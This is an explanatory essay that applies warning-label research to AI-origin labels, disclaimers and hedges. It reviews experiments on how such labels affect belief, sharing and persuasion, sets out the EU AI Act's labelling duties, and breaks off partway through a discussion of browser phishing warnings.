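# Disclosing uncertainty and AI origin to users: what warning label research predicts

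## What warnings are meant to do and how their effects are measured

A warning is a short message that alerts people to a risk so that they can avoid the harm or make an informed decision about it. *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, by Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, describes how American rules on product warnings began with immediate, toxic hazards, under the Federal Caustic Poison Act of 1927. Warnings now appear on cigarettes, in drug advertisements and beside roads with falling rocks. More recently, social media platforms have begun to mark some posts as false or disputed, and AI companies have begun to attach notices to the text and images their systems produce. The AI notices concern whether a machine made the content and whether the content may be wrong. Researchers in ergonomics, psychology and marketing have studied for decades when product warnings work, and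 their results yield predictions about the newer notices.

Suppose a cat owner asks a chatbot whether peace lilies are poisonous to cats. The answer appears under a small grey tag, "AI-generated". It explains that the plant contains crystals that irritate a cat's mouth, and that true lilies are far more dangerous because they damage the kidneys. It then adds, "I'm not sure, but one bite probably doesn't need a vet." A permanent line at the bottom of the screen reads, "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."

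The tag is an origin label, a notice that someone made or altered the content with AI. It doesn't indicate whether the content is true. The line at the bottom is a blanket disclaimer, the same caution under every answer. The words "I'm not sure, but" are a hedge, which marks one particular claim as uncertain. The screen has no veracity warning, which is a notice that a claim is false, disputed or misleading. One might appear later if the cat owner posted the answer on a social network and a fact-checker added a banner. She can use these notices in quite different ways, though people tend to group them all as "disclosure". The hedge helps her pick out the weak sentence, but the tag and the footer don't, because they would be there even if every sentence were right.

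*On-product Warnings as Reminders*, by Smith, gives two established purposes of warnings: to let people make informed decisions and to reduce injury and damage. It adds a more recent suggestion, that seeing a warning reminds people of a hazard they already know about. Whether a warning succeeds depends on which purpose it is judged by. If the cat owner reads the tag, understands that a machine wrote the answer and trusts it anyway, the tag has fully informed her without preventing any harm.

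### From source to behaviour

Many warning researchers organise their evidence around the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which dates from the late 1990s. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) presents the model as a chain in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The receiver must then pay attention to the message, understand it, accept it given their existing beliefs and attitudes, and feel motivated to act on it before it affects their behaviour.

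The source, meaning whoever issues the warning, affects how believable the warning seems and how hazardous the product seems. Andrews (2011), in *Warnings and Disclosures*, cites a study in which the words "Government Warning" helped people detect alcohol warnings faster. For the tag and the footer in the cat owner's answer, the source is the company that runs the chatbot. The hedge is more unusual because it comes from the same chatbot it warns about.

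The channel is the medium that carries the warning, such as print, sound, a pop-up, or a grey line under a text box. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor's adaptation of C-HIP to computer security, places messages on a scale from active to passive. An active message interrupts the user's task, and the most active ones block it until the user responds. A passive message, like the tag and the footer, is visible to users who look but doesn't interrupt them.

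Later versions of the model, such as the one in Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue*, split attention into two stages. The receiver's attention has to switch to the warning and then stay on it long enough to take it in. Good placement can almost ensure that attention switches. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet that their task involved. On-screen indicators can attract much less attention. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most users never tried to look for the padlock icon that marks a secure web connection.

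According to Wogalter and colleagues, a good warning has four parts that help people understand it: a signal word such as DANGER, a description of the hazard, the consequences, and an instruction for avoiding them. The footer under the cat owner's answer loosely describes a hazard (mistakes) but gives no consequences, and its instruction is so broad that she must work out for herself what counts as important. Andrews reports that people understand general advisories like "consult your doctor" less well than specific ones. The footer does have the advantage of being short, since people understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones.

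A reader can notice and understand a warning but still think it is wrong or meant for someone else. According to Andrews, frequent drinkers are likely to know the text warnings on alcohol but find them less believable than occasional drinkers do. In studies that Wogalter and colleagues review, people who know a product well also see less hazard in it. Someone who has asked a chatbot two hundred questions without obvious harm has this kind of familiarity.

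Motivation depends on whether the user thinks acting is worth the effort. Cranor notes that security messages often interrupt users' tasks, and that users who mind the delay more than the risk tend to ignore them. To check the answer about the peace lily, the owner has to find and read a veterinary site, which is roughly the work the chatbot was meant to save. Even a motivated person can fail at the final step, as in Cranor's example of a user who knows her anti-virus software is out of date but cannot find the menu item that updates it.

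The model's central claim is that any of the stages "can be a bottleneck that causes processing to stop" (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001, *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*). In a hypothetical example, if 60% of readers notice a footer, 80% of those understand it, half of those believe it applies to the answer in front of them, and half of those care enough to check, then 12% of readers check (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). Perfect wording, which would raise comprehension to 100%, would increase that share only to 15%, and wording would make no difference if nobody noticed the footer.

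The chain is a simplification. Cranor cautions that it is not strictly linear, since people skip some steps and repeat others. Wogalter and colleagues note that a familiar warning can remind people of a hazard even when they give the warning little conscious attention. The chain works best as a checklist for finding where a notice failed.

### What product warnings achieve

An old objection to warning label research is that on-product warnings have no measurable effect on people's behavior or product safety. If that were right, there would be little point in asking which design faults make an AI notice fail, because a well-designed notice would fail too.

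The main reply comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) combined 15 studies covering 79 experimental conditions. According to Andrews, it found that warnings increased safe behaviour among both students and non-students, although compliance varied widely and a few studies showed a boomerang effect, in which a warning backfires.

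In a 2004 meta-analysis of more than 44 studies, Argo and Main found that vivid design, placement on the product itself and an unfamiliar product all increased attention to warnings, but none of the factors they examined changed comprehension. Andrews also reports from their work that familiarity and a higher cost of complying increased compliance, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the literature and may be an error in the summary. Wogalter and colleagues cite studies in which familiarity was associated with a lower likelihood of compliance. Visual Expert, the website of a specialist who is sceptical of much warning research, says that cost makes compliance less likely and calls its importance one of the field's few solid findings.

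A much larger synthesis, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), covers 243 effect sizes from 66 articles. It reports each effect as a correlation, r, between the label and an outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It also separates labels that urge people to cut down on or stop using a product from labels that urge them to use it safely.

| Outcome | Labels urging people to cut down or stop (r) | Labels urging safe use (r) |
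|---|---|---|
| Attention | .32 | .35 |
| Comprehension | .37 | .29 |
| Recall | .31 | .32 |
| Judgement | .22 | .21 |
| Behaviour | .18 | .39 |

If two groups are the same size, one with a label and one without, and half of all the people in them behave safely, then an r of .18 means that about 59% of people with the label behave safely, compared with 41% of those without it. An r of .39 means roughly 70% compared with 30%.

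For labels about cutting down, the effects mostly shrink towards the end of the chain, as C-HIP would lead one to expect. Safe-use labels break the pattern, because they move behaviour more than they move judgement. Perhaps people put on the gloves without revising their opinion of the chemical. (Some caution is in order here: different studies probably supplied the different rows, so a column does not trace one group of people through the stages.)

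It is unclear which column applies to an AI notice. The footer "Check important information" is worded as an instruction for safe use, and the .39 would suggest that it might work fairly well. But it is closer to a request to cut down in the effort involved, because putting on gloves takes a few seconds, while checking an answer can take most of the time that the chatbot saved. An origin label on its own contains no request, so neither figure for behaviour predicts its effect.

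Grummon and Hall (2020), in *Sugary drink warnings*, pooled 23 experiments with 16,241 people and concluded that the warnings change behaviour as well as perceptions and intentions. Andrews cites evidence from outside the laboratory of a small but statistically significant fall in drinking among pregnant women who were light drinkers, six months after warning labels appeared on alcohol.

The objection still holds in a narrower form. Visual Expert argues that participants in a study give up nothing by saying they would comply, and that the study makes them think about safety, which is a minor concern in ordinary life when people are pursuing some other goal. Wogalter and colleagues, who are far more hopeful about warnings, concede that hardly anyone has evaluated warnings in actual use, and that cost and danger rule out compliance studies in many situations. Warnings do change behaviour compared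 with a control group, though the effects are modest and vary widely. It is much less clear whether those effects last over years of ordinary use, or how many injuries warnings prevent.

### Discernment and appropriate reliance

A warning label on drain cleaner is nearly always meant to make people more careful, and a customer who is too careful loses little. But much of the information that gets a warning label is true, and readers are worse off if they stop believing it. Researchers therefore need a measure that covers both true and false items, such as discernment, which is belief in true items minus belief in false items. In the hypothetical example below, readers initially believe 70% of the true headlines they see and 40% of the false ones.

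| Condition | Belief in true items | Belief in false items | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Notice A, which lowers all belief by 10 points | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Notice B, which lowers only false belief by 10 points | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

A researcher who tested only false headlines would rate the two notices as equally good, even though Notice A made readers more sceptical without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

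A warning that lowers belief in true and false items equally may be worse than its unchanged discernment score suggests. Discernment gives true and false items equal weight, but few sources are half false. If a chatbot gets 90 answers in 100 right and a footer makes a user who used to accept them all reject a tenth at random, she rejects, on average, nine correct answers for every wrong one.

For chatbots, the corresponding standard is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. The disclaimer footer is the same under right and wrong answers, so it can only help users tell them apart indirectly, by prompting them to check. It therefore matters a lot whether people who see a disclaimer check the answers or only feel less sure of them.

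### Belief, intention and behaviour

Experiments on notices usually measure one of three outcomes: how accurate people think an item is, whether they say they would share it or act on it, or what they actually do. Observing behaviour is the most expensive method and the least common, so researchers often use stated intentions as a proxy.

Using ratings in place of observed compliance is risky. Wogalter and colleagues report that ratings of a product's hazard, the likelihood of injury, the severity of injury, carefulness and likely compliance correlate so strongly that they seem to measure a single thing. An experimenter who finds an effect on all five may therefore have found only one effect, and none of the ratings measures actual compliance. Beliefs and feelings also don't always change together. Noar (2020) found that pictorial cigarette warnings increase emotional responses to risk and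 some judgements about it, but have no statistically significant effect on belief in the risk of disease (d = .06, or six hundredths of a standard deviation).

A drop in belief in an online story does not guarantee a drop in sharing, because a person may share a story she thinks is false because it is funny, or believe a story and keep it to herself. Chatbot users' beliefs and stated intentions can also differ from what they do. Our cat owner could rate the answer as doubtful, tell a researcher that she would ring the vet, and then not ring.

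Most studies also don't test whether a warning's effects last. Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera (2026), in *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms*, reviewed 17 experiments and field studies of security warnings. Most of the studies measured immediate responses such as clicks, choices and response times. Few checked comprehension, none formally measured whether users' trust matched the system's reliability, and none examined whether any effect lasted. Chiantera and colleagues distinguish compliance, such as closing a phishing email after a warning, from learning, such as later spotting a similar email without help. An AI notice that taught people which questions chatbots tend to get wrong would be more useful than one that only made them hesitate briefly, but a single-session experiment can't show which effect a notice had.

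### The argument from product warnings, and its weak points

The case for carrying these findings over to AI runs as follows.

1. Origin labels, veracity warnings, blanket disclaimers and hedges are warnings.
2. Warnings fail in known ways. People overlook them, stop noticing them after repetition, resist them, or draw conclusions from their absence (in the implied truth effect, items without a warning gain credibility because other items carry one).
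3. So these notices will fail in those ways.

Under the definition Andrews uses, warnings are disclosures that alert consumers to risks or harms. A veracity warning fits that definition well, and a blanket disclaimer fits it loosely. An origin label may not fit at all, since "AI-generated" is equally true of an excellent translation and a fabricated photograph. Cranor separates warnings, which call for immediate action against a hazard, from messages that describe the characteristics of something and leave the user to judge. An origin label is worded as a description, but Cranor adds that a description can function as a warning when it helps people reduce a risk. Whether an origin label works as a warning therefore depends on what readers take it to mean, which experiments can test.

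A hedge also differs from a typical warning in that it comes from the speaker rather than a third party and sits inside the sentence it qualifies. Anyone who reads the claim has probably read the hedge too, so attention should be less of an obstacle. The hedge also changes the claim itself, since "I'm not sure, but one bite probably doesn't need a vet" commits the speaker to less than the same sentence without "I'm not sure". And because speakers can hedge some sentences and not others, a hedge can carry information that a fixed footer cannot, provided that the speaker is well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are correct.

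The second premise also has a gap, because much of the evidence concerns physical products. Research on forewarning, in which people learn that a persuasive message is coming, is closer to the case of AI answers. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which warned people were less persuaded, with a mean r of .18. The effect is modest, and reducing persuasion is helpful only when the message is wrong.

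Some of the known ways warnings fail depend more than others on readers taking the label as a sign of danger. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies in which attention to security warnings fell after two or three exposures. In its own brain scans, responses faded with repetition for ordinary software screenshots as well as for warnings. Readers should therefore pay less attention to an origin label after repeated exposure, even if none of them sees it as a sign of danger. Reactance, a motivated push against a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose, occurs only when readers feel pressed to do or think something, and a two-word tag may not create that pressure.

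## What an AI-origin label says, and what readers take it to say

A company may label AI content to tell people how it was made or to warn them that it may be false. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, call a label process-based if it describes how content was made, as an origin label does, and harm-based if it signals that the content could mislead, as a veracity warning does.

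The choice of aim affects what a scheme covers and how its success is judged, as well as the label's wording. A process-based scheme has to cover everything AI made, harmless or not, and it succeeds if readers learn where a picture came from, even if they share it just as often. A harm-based scheme covers a much smaller set of misleading items, and it fails if people still believe them and pass them on. The technical problem also differs, because a watermark can show that a picture came from an image generator but not whether the caption is true.

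For a fabricated photograph of a politician's arrest, both aims call for a label. They come apart in cases like these:

| Item | Process-based label? | Harm-based label? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate article that AI drafted and an editor checked | Yes | No |
| A real photograph of a flood, with a caption giving the wrong country | No | Yes |
| A portrait in which an AI tool has lightened the shadows | Depends how much AI has to be involved | No |

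The flood photograph is the most troublesome example for anyone who hopes that origin labels will curb misinformation. A camera took it and only the caption is false, so even a flawless system would not label it as AI-made. The portrait raises the question of how much AI editing should trigger a label. If any use of AI counts, a great many holiday snaps will be labeled and readers will learn little from the label. If only edits that change what a picture appears to show count, the platform is judging the picture's potential to mislead, so a label that is supposed to describe how the picture was made depends on a judgment about harm.

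In a survey close to the article and flood cases, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*) asked 1,354 participants to judge true and false claims, some accompanied by human-made images and some by AI-generated ones. Labels lowered belief in false claims with AI images, as legislators hope. They also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones, presumably because those images carried no label. Participants seem to have used the label as a rough guide to whether the claim was true, though it only discloses the image's origin.

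### Labels on misleading images

The wording of a label affects how readers interpret it. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, earlier research had shown that people correctly associate "AI Generated" with AI content but take "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. Wittenberg and colleagues tested how such wordings affect belief in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post, with or without a small banner under its image, which journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task meant to distract them, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

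The October experiment compared labels modelled on ones that platforms already used. In December the researchers built labels from separate parts. A label could state that the image was edited or digitally altered, or that it was generated with AI, with or without a statement that the image "could mislead people". The table gives the change in belief relative to an unlabelled post, in standard deviations (SD). The paper reports average effects for the parts of the December labels, and the three approximate figures are calculated from those averages.

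| Label | Month | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | October | −0.14 |
| "False" | October | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | October | −0.27 |
| Altered | December | about −0.17 |
| AI-generated | December | about −0.23 |
| Could mislead | December | about −0.21 |
| Altered, and could mislead | December | −0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | December | −0.34 |

These effects are modest. A fall of 0.14 SD moves a reader from the middle of the unlabelled group to roughly its 44th percentile. In October, "Manipulated" lowered belief significantly more than "AI-Generated" did, but the difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could have been due to chance.

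In December, the labels that combined statements about AI and about misleading people lowered belief the most. They lowered it by 0.34 SD, less than the 0.44 SD or so expected if the two statements' effects had simply added up, though that shortfall could be chance. Ratings of the image's credibility fell by 0.38 SD instead of the expected 0.56 SD or so, and that shortfall was statistically significant.

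The likely reason is that the process-based label, "AI-generated", already suggests to readers that they shouldn't believe the content, so adding the harm-based warning that it could mislead people partly repeats the message. When Wittenberg and colleagues asked people in December how much their label had helped them judge whether the content was true or false, those who saw "AI-generated" rated it 0.21 SD higher than those who saw the statement that the image could mislead. They did so even though "AI-generated" gives no information about truth and the other label was written to help people judge it.

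The plain AI label barely changed what people said they would do. Willingness to share fell by 0.04 SD in October and 0.07 SD in December, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. The October labels that didn't mention AI all reduced sharing, liking and looking for more information. Part of the explanation may be that the plain AI label reduced belief only slightly, which would have little effect on behaviour. The labels may also imply different things about the person sharing, since passing on a post marked "False" is more embarrassing than passing on an AI picture.

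The AI label didn't make people more interested in looking for more information either. A label that prompted readers to check what they read could do a lot of good even if it didn't lower belief.

Wittenberg and colleagues point out that the weak effect on engagement is a failure only on the harm-based view. It would suit a platform that wants to inform people about AI art without driving them away from it. But the experiments can't show whether the drop in belief was good in general, because they included no true items and so couldn't measure discernment.

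### Labels on true content

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. In the first, Americans saw 16 news headlines, half true and half false. For each story, some people saw the original headline and others saw one that ChatGPT had written from the same article. Different groups saw AI labels on all the AI headlines, on half of them, on a mixture of AI and human headlines, or on none. Another group saw "False" labels on all the false headlines.

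The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, while the "False" label lowered them by 9.33, so readers clearly didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". But the AI label lowered ratings whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. Notice A had the same effect in the earlier hypothetical example, lowering belief in everything without changing discernment. The "False" label appeared only on false headlines, so it improves discernment almost automatically as long as the fact-checkers are right.

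Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by about 0.17 points on a six-point scale. That is roughly an eighth of the 1.32-point gap between true and false headlines when readers saw no labels. Readers in the unlabelled group rated ChatGPT's headlines slightly more accurate than the human originals, by 0.23 points, so the penalty seems to come from the label itself.

The second experiment tested why the label lowered belief. Some participants saw the label with no explanation, as on most platforms. Others learned that AI had only improved the clarity and style of the text, that it had written a first draft, or that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered belief only when it came with no explanation or with the explanation that AI had done everything. So people who see an unexplained "AI-generated" label assume that humans had little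 to do with the article.

This is a problem even for someone who cares only about the process-based aim. Take an editor who has AI write a first draft, checks it line by line and labels the article honestly. Her typical reader will form a false belief about how she made the article and trust it a little less as a result. The label is technically accurate, but it misinforms readers about the process it is meant to disclose. A fuller label might do better. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI content in social media feeds, describes a study in which readers responded more favourably to AI news images when the publisher explained that it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it gave a simple disclaimer. The paper adds that the images still reduced trust in the publisher somewhat compared with photographs.

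Both headline experiments used online volunteers, who may not react like everyone else. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) therefore ran a similar test on a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It also reduced interest in the policy but had no significant effect on support for it or on general worry about misinformation.

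The accuracy penalty is small, and it isn't limited to online volunteers. It may also depend on how much people know about AI. Half of the British sample first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news. Wang and colleagues had predicted that this would make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. That fits the finding about full automation fairly well if people who know less about AI assume the label means something worse than it does. The explanation didn't define the label, though, so other explanations are possible. In the study, 53% of people said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. A public that uses chatbots every day might well react differently.

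### A study in which labels helped false posts

*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI labels made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible. This is worse than if labels lowered belief in everything by about the same amount, which would be a nuisance to honest publishers and a mild check on dishonest ones.

In spring 2024, 433 people in China each read eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four from accurate scientific explanations and four from rumours listed by an official debunking site. For each reader, a random selection of the posts carried a red line at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Readers rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

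Correct posts scored 0.209 points lower with the label than without it. The size of the rise for false posts is less clear. The paper gives a coefficient of −0.922, which is most likely the difference between the label's effects on correct and false posts. If so, the label raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points and reduced discernment by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. That would be a far larger effect than any in the other studies.

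Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see machines as objective, which helps a false post that sounds factual, and also as cold, which hurts a correct post that has to explain something. Each idea is plausible on its own, but seeing machines as objective should help correct posts too. The explanation therefore works only if each stereotype affects some posts and not others, which the experiment didn't test.

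Both changes may stem from how the researchers chose the posts. After a trial run, they kept correct posts only if readers had rated them above 3.5, and false posts only if readers had rated them between 1.5 and 2.5. The correct posts therefore started high and the false ones low, so anything that makes ratings less extreme will lower the correct posts and raise the false ones. A red notice might do this by making readers less sure of their first impressions, which would move their ratings towards the middle of the scale. This would explain the direction of both changes, but perhaps not why ratings of false posts rose more than three times as much as ratings of correct posts fell.

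Another reason for caution is that the misinformation result rests on four false posts, all about health. Participants also knew in advance that some posts would be wrong, and they saw labelled and unlabelled posts side by side, so they may have compared them in ways that a person scrolling through a feed wouldn't. On food safety, the label helped false posts less among people with a more negative view of AI, but on disease prevention such views made no significant difference. Lin and Zhang think China's more favourable public opinion of AI may explain why their results differ from Western ones, but no one has yet run the same experiment in both places.

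In other studies, however, AI labels lowered belief in false content, including misleading images in the American experiments, false claims with AI images in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, and false headlines in Altay and Gilardi's work. The loss of credibility for correct content is probably real, since it has appeared in several countries and formats. Only a single result, though a striking one, shows labels making false content more credible. That justifies testing labels on health misinformation before relying on them there, but it is a poor basis for claiming that AI labels generally have this effect.

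### Belief about origin without a loss of persuasion

All of these studies asked people how accurate or credible something seemed. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether people changed their minds. They had GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Then 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of the policies from 0 to 100, read the message for it and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

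Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. Yet the messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no detectable difference to that effect. Support was an estimated 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label may therefore have removed up to about a fifth of the messages' effect, but the data are just as compatible with its having removed none.

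The comparison with the human label is a little less clear. Among participants who believed the label, messages labelled as AI-written were 1.82 points less persuasive than those labelled as human-written, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Older participants also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. But under most labelling laws human writing would carry no label, so, as Gallegos and colleagues argue, the comparison with unlabelled messages is the one that matters for policy.

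People can accept that a machine wrote a message and be just as persuaded by it if they are following an argument rather than taking the writer's word. Someone who reads a headline that a bridge has collapsed has only the source to rely on, so if she doubts the source, she will doubt the report. But if she reads an argument that colleges should pay athletes because the athletes bring in large sums and risk injury, she can weigh those reasons herself, and their quality doesn't depend on who wrote them. The messages in this experiment relied heavily on evidence. They also cited expert endorsements, which require trust in the experts rather than in the writer.

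In the British study, the split was milder. The label made the article on basic income seem less accurate but didn't reduce support for the policy. Readers may have suspected that a few details were wrong and still found the overall case appealing. Or they may have judged the policy mostly by their existing views, which the label gave them no reason to revise.

An origin label also differs from the forewarnings that reduce persuasion, which give people a reason to prepare counterarguments. Readers learn from "AI-generated" what wrote the text, but not the motive behind it. In terms of the C-HIP model, these readers noticed, understood and accepted the label but had no particular reason to act on it.

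Gallegos and colleagues found no effect on perceived accuracy either, whereas the headline and British studies found a small drop. The word "expert" in the Gallegos label may have prevented that drop, and a platform's label won't include the word. The amount of argument in the messages may also have mattered.

The result isn't simply a failure of labelling, because the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages. A label that made those messages less persuasive would have made readers less likely to accept reasonable arguments. A drop in persuasiveness would be desirable for propaganda full of invented statistics, but the experiment doesn't show whether the label would produce one. The words "AI-generated" don't help readers distinguish the two kinds of message.

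### What the law requires

The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. It divides the work between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use the systems professionally. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duties that concern content and conversation are these:

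- Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, unless it is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read and detect. Tools that only do standard editing, such as correcting grammar, are exempt.
- Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written or AI-altered text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

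Another duty covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

Providers got extra time, until 2 December 2026, to meet the machine-readable marking duty for systems already on the market before 2 August. The delay didn't apply to the duties to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot or to visibly label deepfakes and published text. Deployers don't have to label deepfakes they made before August.

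The exemptions are wide. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, so they have no duty to label the deepfakes they make, and the law exempts authorised police uses. Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Text needs no label if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. Under the guidelines, a human review must at least check the facts, so a quick grammar check isn't enough.

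Because of this last exemption, Article 50 requires a label on an AI-drafted article that nobody has checked, but not on one that an editor has properly checked. A legally required label therefore implies that no one has both checked the text and taken responsibility for it, which is useful evidence about reliability and close to what Altay and Gilardi's readers assumed. But careful publishers may also label checked articles voluntarily, and readers cannot tell the two kinds of label apart.

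The Act's rule on deepfakes is also a mixture, because it uses a harm-based test to decide which content needs a process-based label. Under the Act, a picture, video or sound recording is a deepfake if AI made or altered it, it resembles real people, things, places or events, and a person would wrongly take it as genuine or true. The test is whether the content could mislead, regardless of intent. A realistic AI-generated video of a politician giving a speech therefore counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. When content does count, the deployer only has to disclose that it is artificial.

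The same test decides whether most retouched pictures count as deepfakes. According to the guidelines, colour correction, noise reduction, cosmetic adjustments or the removal of a passer-by may be too minor to make a picture a deepfake, but substantial AI editing of the background in a news photograph may well be enough. The flood photograph with the wrong caption is not a deepfake, because no one generated or altered it.

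The rule on visible labels for text doesn't apply to the little grey tag on the cat owner's answer about peace lilies either, because an answer that only she can see isn't published text. If she posted it for her friends, she would be exempt because her use is personal. Her chatbot's provider must still make sure she knows that she is talking to AI, and must mark the output in a machine-readable form.

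Social media companies that only carry other people's AI content aren't deployers under the AI Act. But the Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deceptive generated or manipulated media as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, describe this as a clear expectation and not a direct obligation. It applies to fakes that could cause harm, made with any technology, including ordinary photo editors. In an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, they found that the platforms had put AI labels on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in posts on sensitive subjects.

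The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* partly addresses the wording of European labels. Independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, providers who sign commit to marks that are hard to remove and tools for detecting them, and deployers commit to icons or labels that people will notice under normal conditions.

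The code offers three free icons. One pairs "AI" with "generated", another pairs it with "modified", and a basic one has only the letters "AI", though deployers can attach further information to it. In user tests in several EU countries, people found icons with an explanatory word clearer. The code also encourages deployers to add a second layer of detail, such as a note that AI has changed a face. Readers assume a lot from a bare label, so this optional layer may be the most valuable part of the design. "Modified" is also a sensible choice, because people tend to read the Act's own term, "manipulated", as an accusation.

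According to the code's recitals, disclosure should inform people about content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. The European Commission gives the purpose of Article 50 as reducing deception, misinformation and fraud. These positions are compatible only if knowing the origin of content helps people avoid being deceived by it. It surely does for a fake video of a politician, because the video deceives viewers by appearing to be a camera recording. The connection is much weaker for text, and the experiments on headlines give little reason to expect labels to make readers better at telling true from false.

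China's 2025 rules, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, go further in one respect, because they put labelling duties on the platforms where people share content as well as on AI providers. Lin and Zhang describe a requirement for service providers to mark content that AI has generated or synthesised, so the label is process-based. The motive is at least partly harm-based, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues place the rules within a wider campaign against harmful online content such as misinformation. A duty this broad will put labels on a great deal of accurate health advice as well as on rumours, and the Chinese experiment found that labels reduced belief in accurate health advice and increased belief in rumours.

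## Salience: whether a notice is seen and read

An AI label can change what people believe only if they notice it. The experiments on headlines, articles and policy messages made the label easy to notice, because participants had agreed to read whatever the researchers showed them. Someone scrolling through a feed has many other things to look at, so the same label may have less effect there, whether helpful or harmful.

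Salience is how likely a notice is to draw attention, given its size, position, contrast and timing. A red band across a photograph is more salient than a grey tag beneath it. A warning that appears just before a user presses "send" is more salient than one that has been at the bottom of the screen all day.

A reader can see a notice and still misunderstand it, and larger letters wouldn't prevent that. For example, people sometimes take an unexplained "AI-generated" label to mean that AI did all the work.

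A notice can also change behaviour without anyone reading it, if it blocks what they are trying to do. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) reports an experiment on phishing, the use of fake emails and websites to trick people into handing over passwords. Two participants who saw a full-page browser warning closed the window, went back to the email and clicked the link again four or five times, thinking the website was broken. The warning protected them although they never read it, so a high compliance rate doesn't show that a notice has informed anyone.

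### Passive and active warnings in web browsers

The 60 participants in that experiment believed they were in a study of online shopping. They bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from an electronics shop on eBay, using their own credit cards. When they checked their email, they found a fake message telling them to follow a link or lose the order. The link led to a fake login page, where most participants saw a browser warning.

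Firefox dimmed the page and put a box over it that let users leave or continue. Internet Explorer had two warnings. The active one filled the screen and recommended closing the page. The passive one was a small pop-up box that gave no advice and could only be dismissed.

| Warning | People | Saw a warning | Read one in full | Understood its meaning | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
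| Firefox, active | 20 | 20 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 19 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 10 | – | – | – | 9 |

People with the passive warning gave away their details as often as people with no warning, partly because of bad timing. The warning could take five seconds to appear, and if users had already begun typing, their keystrokes dismissed it. Six of the ten missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the login form.

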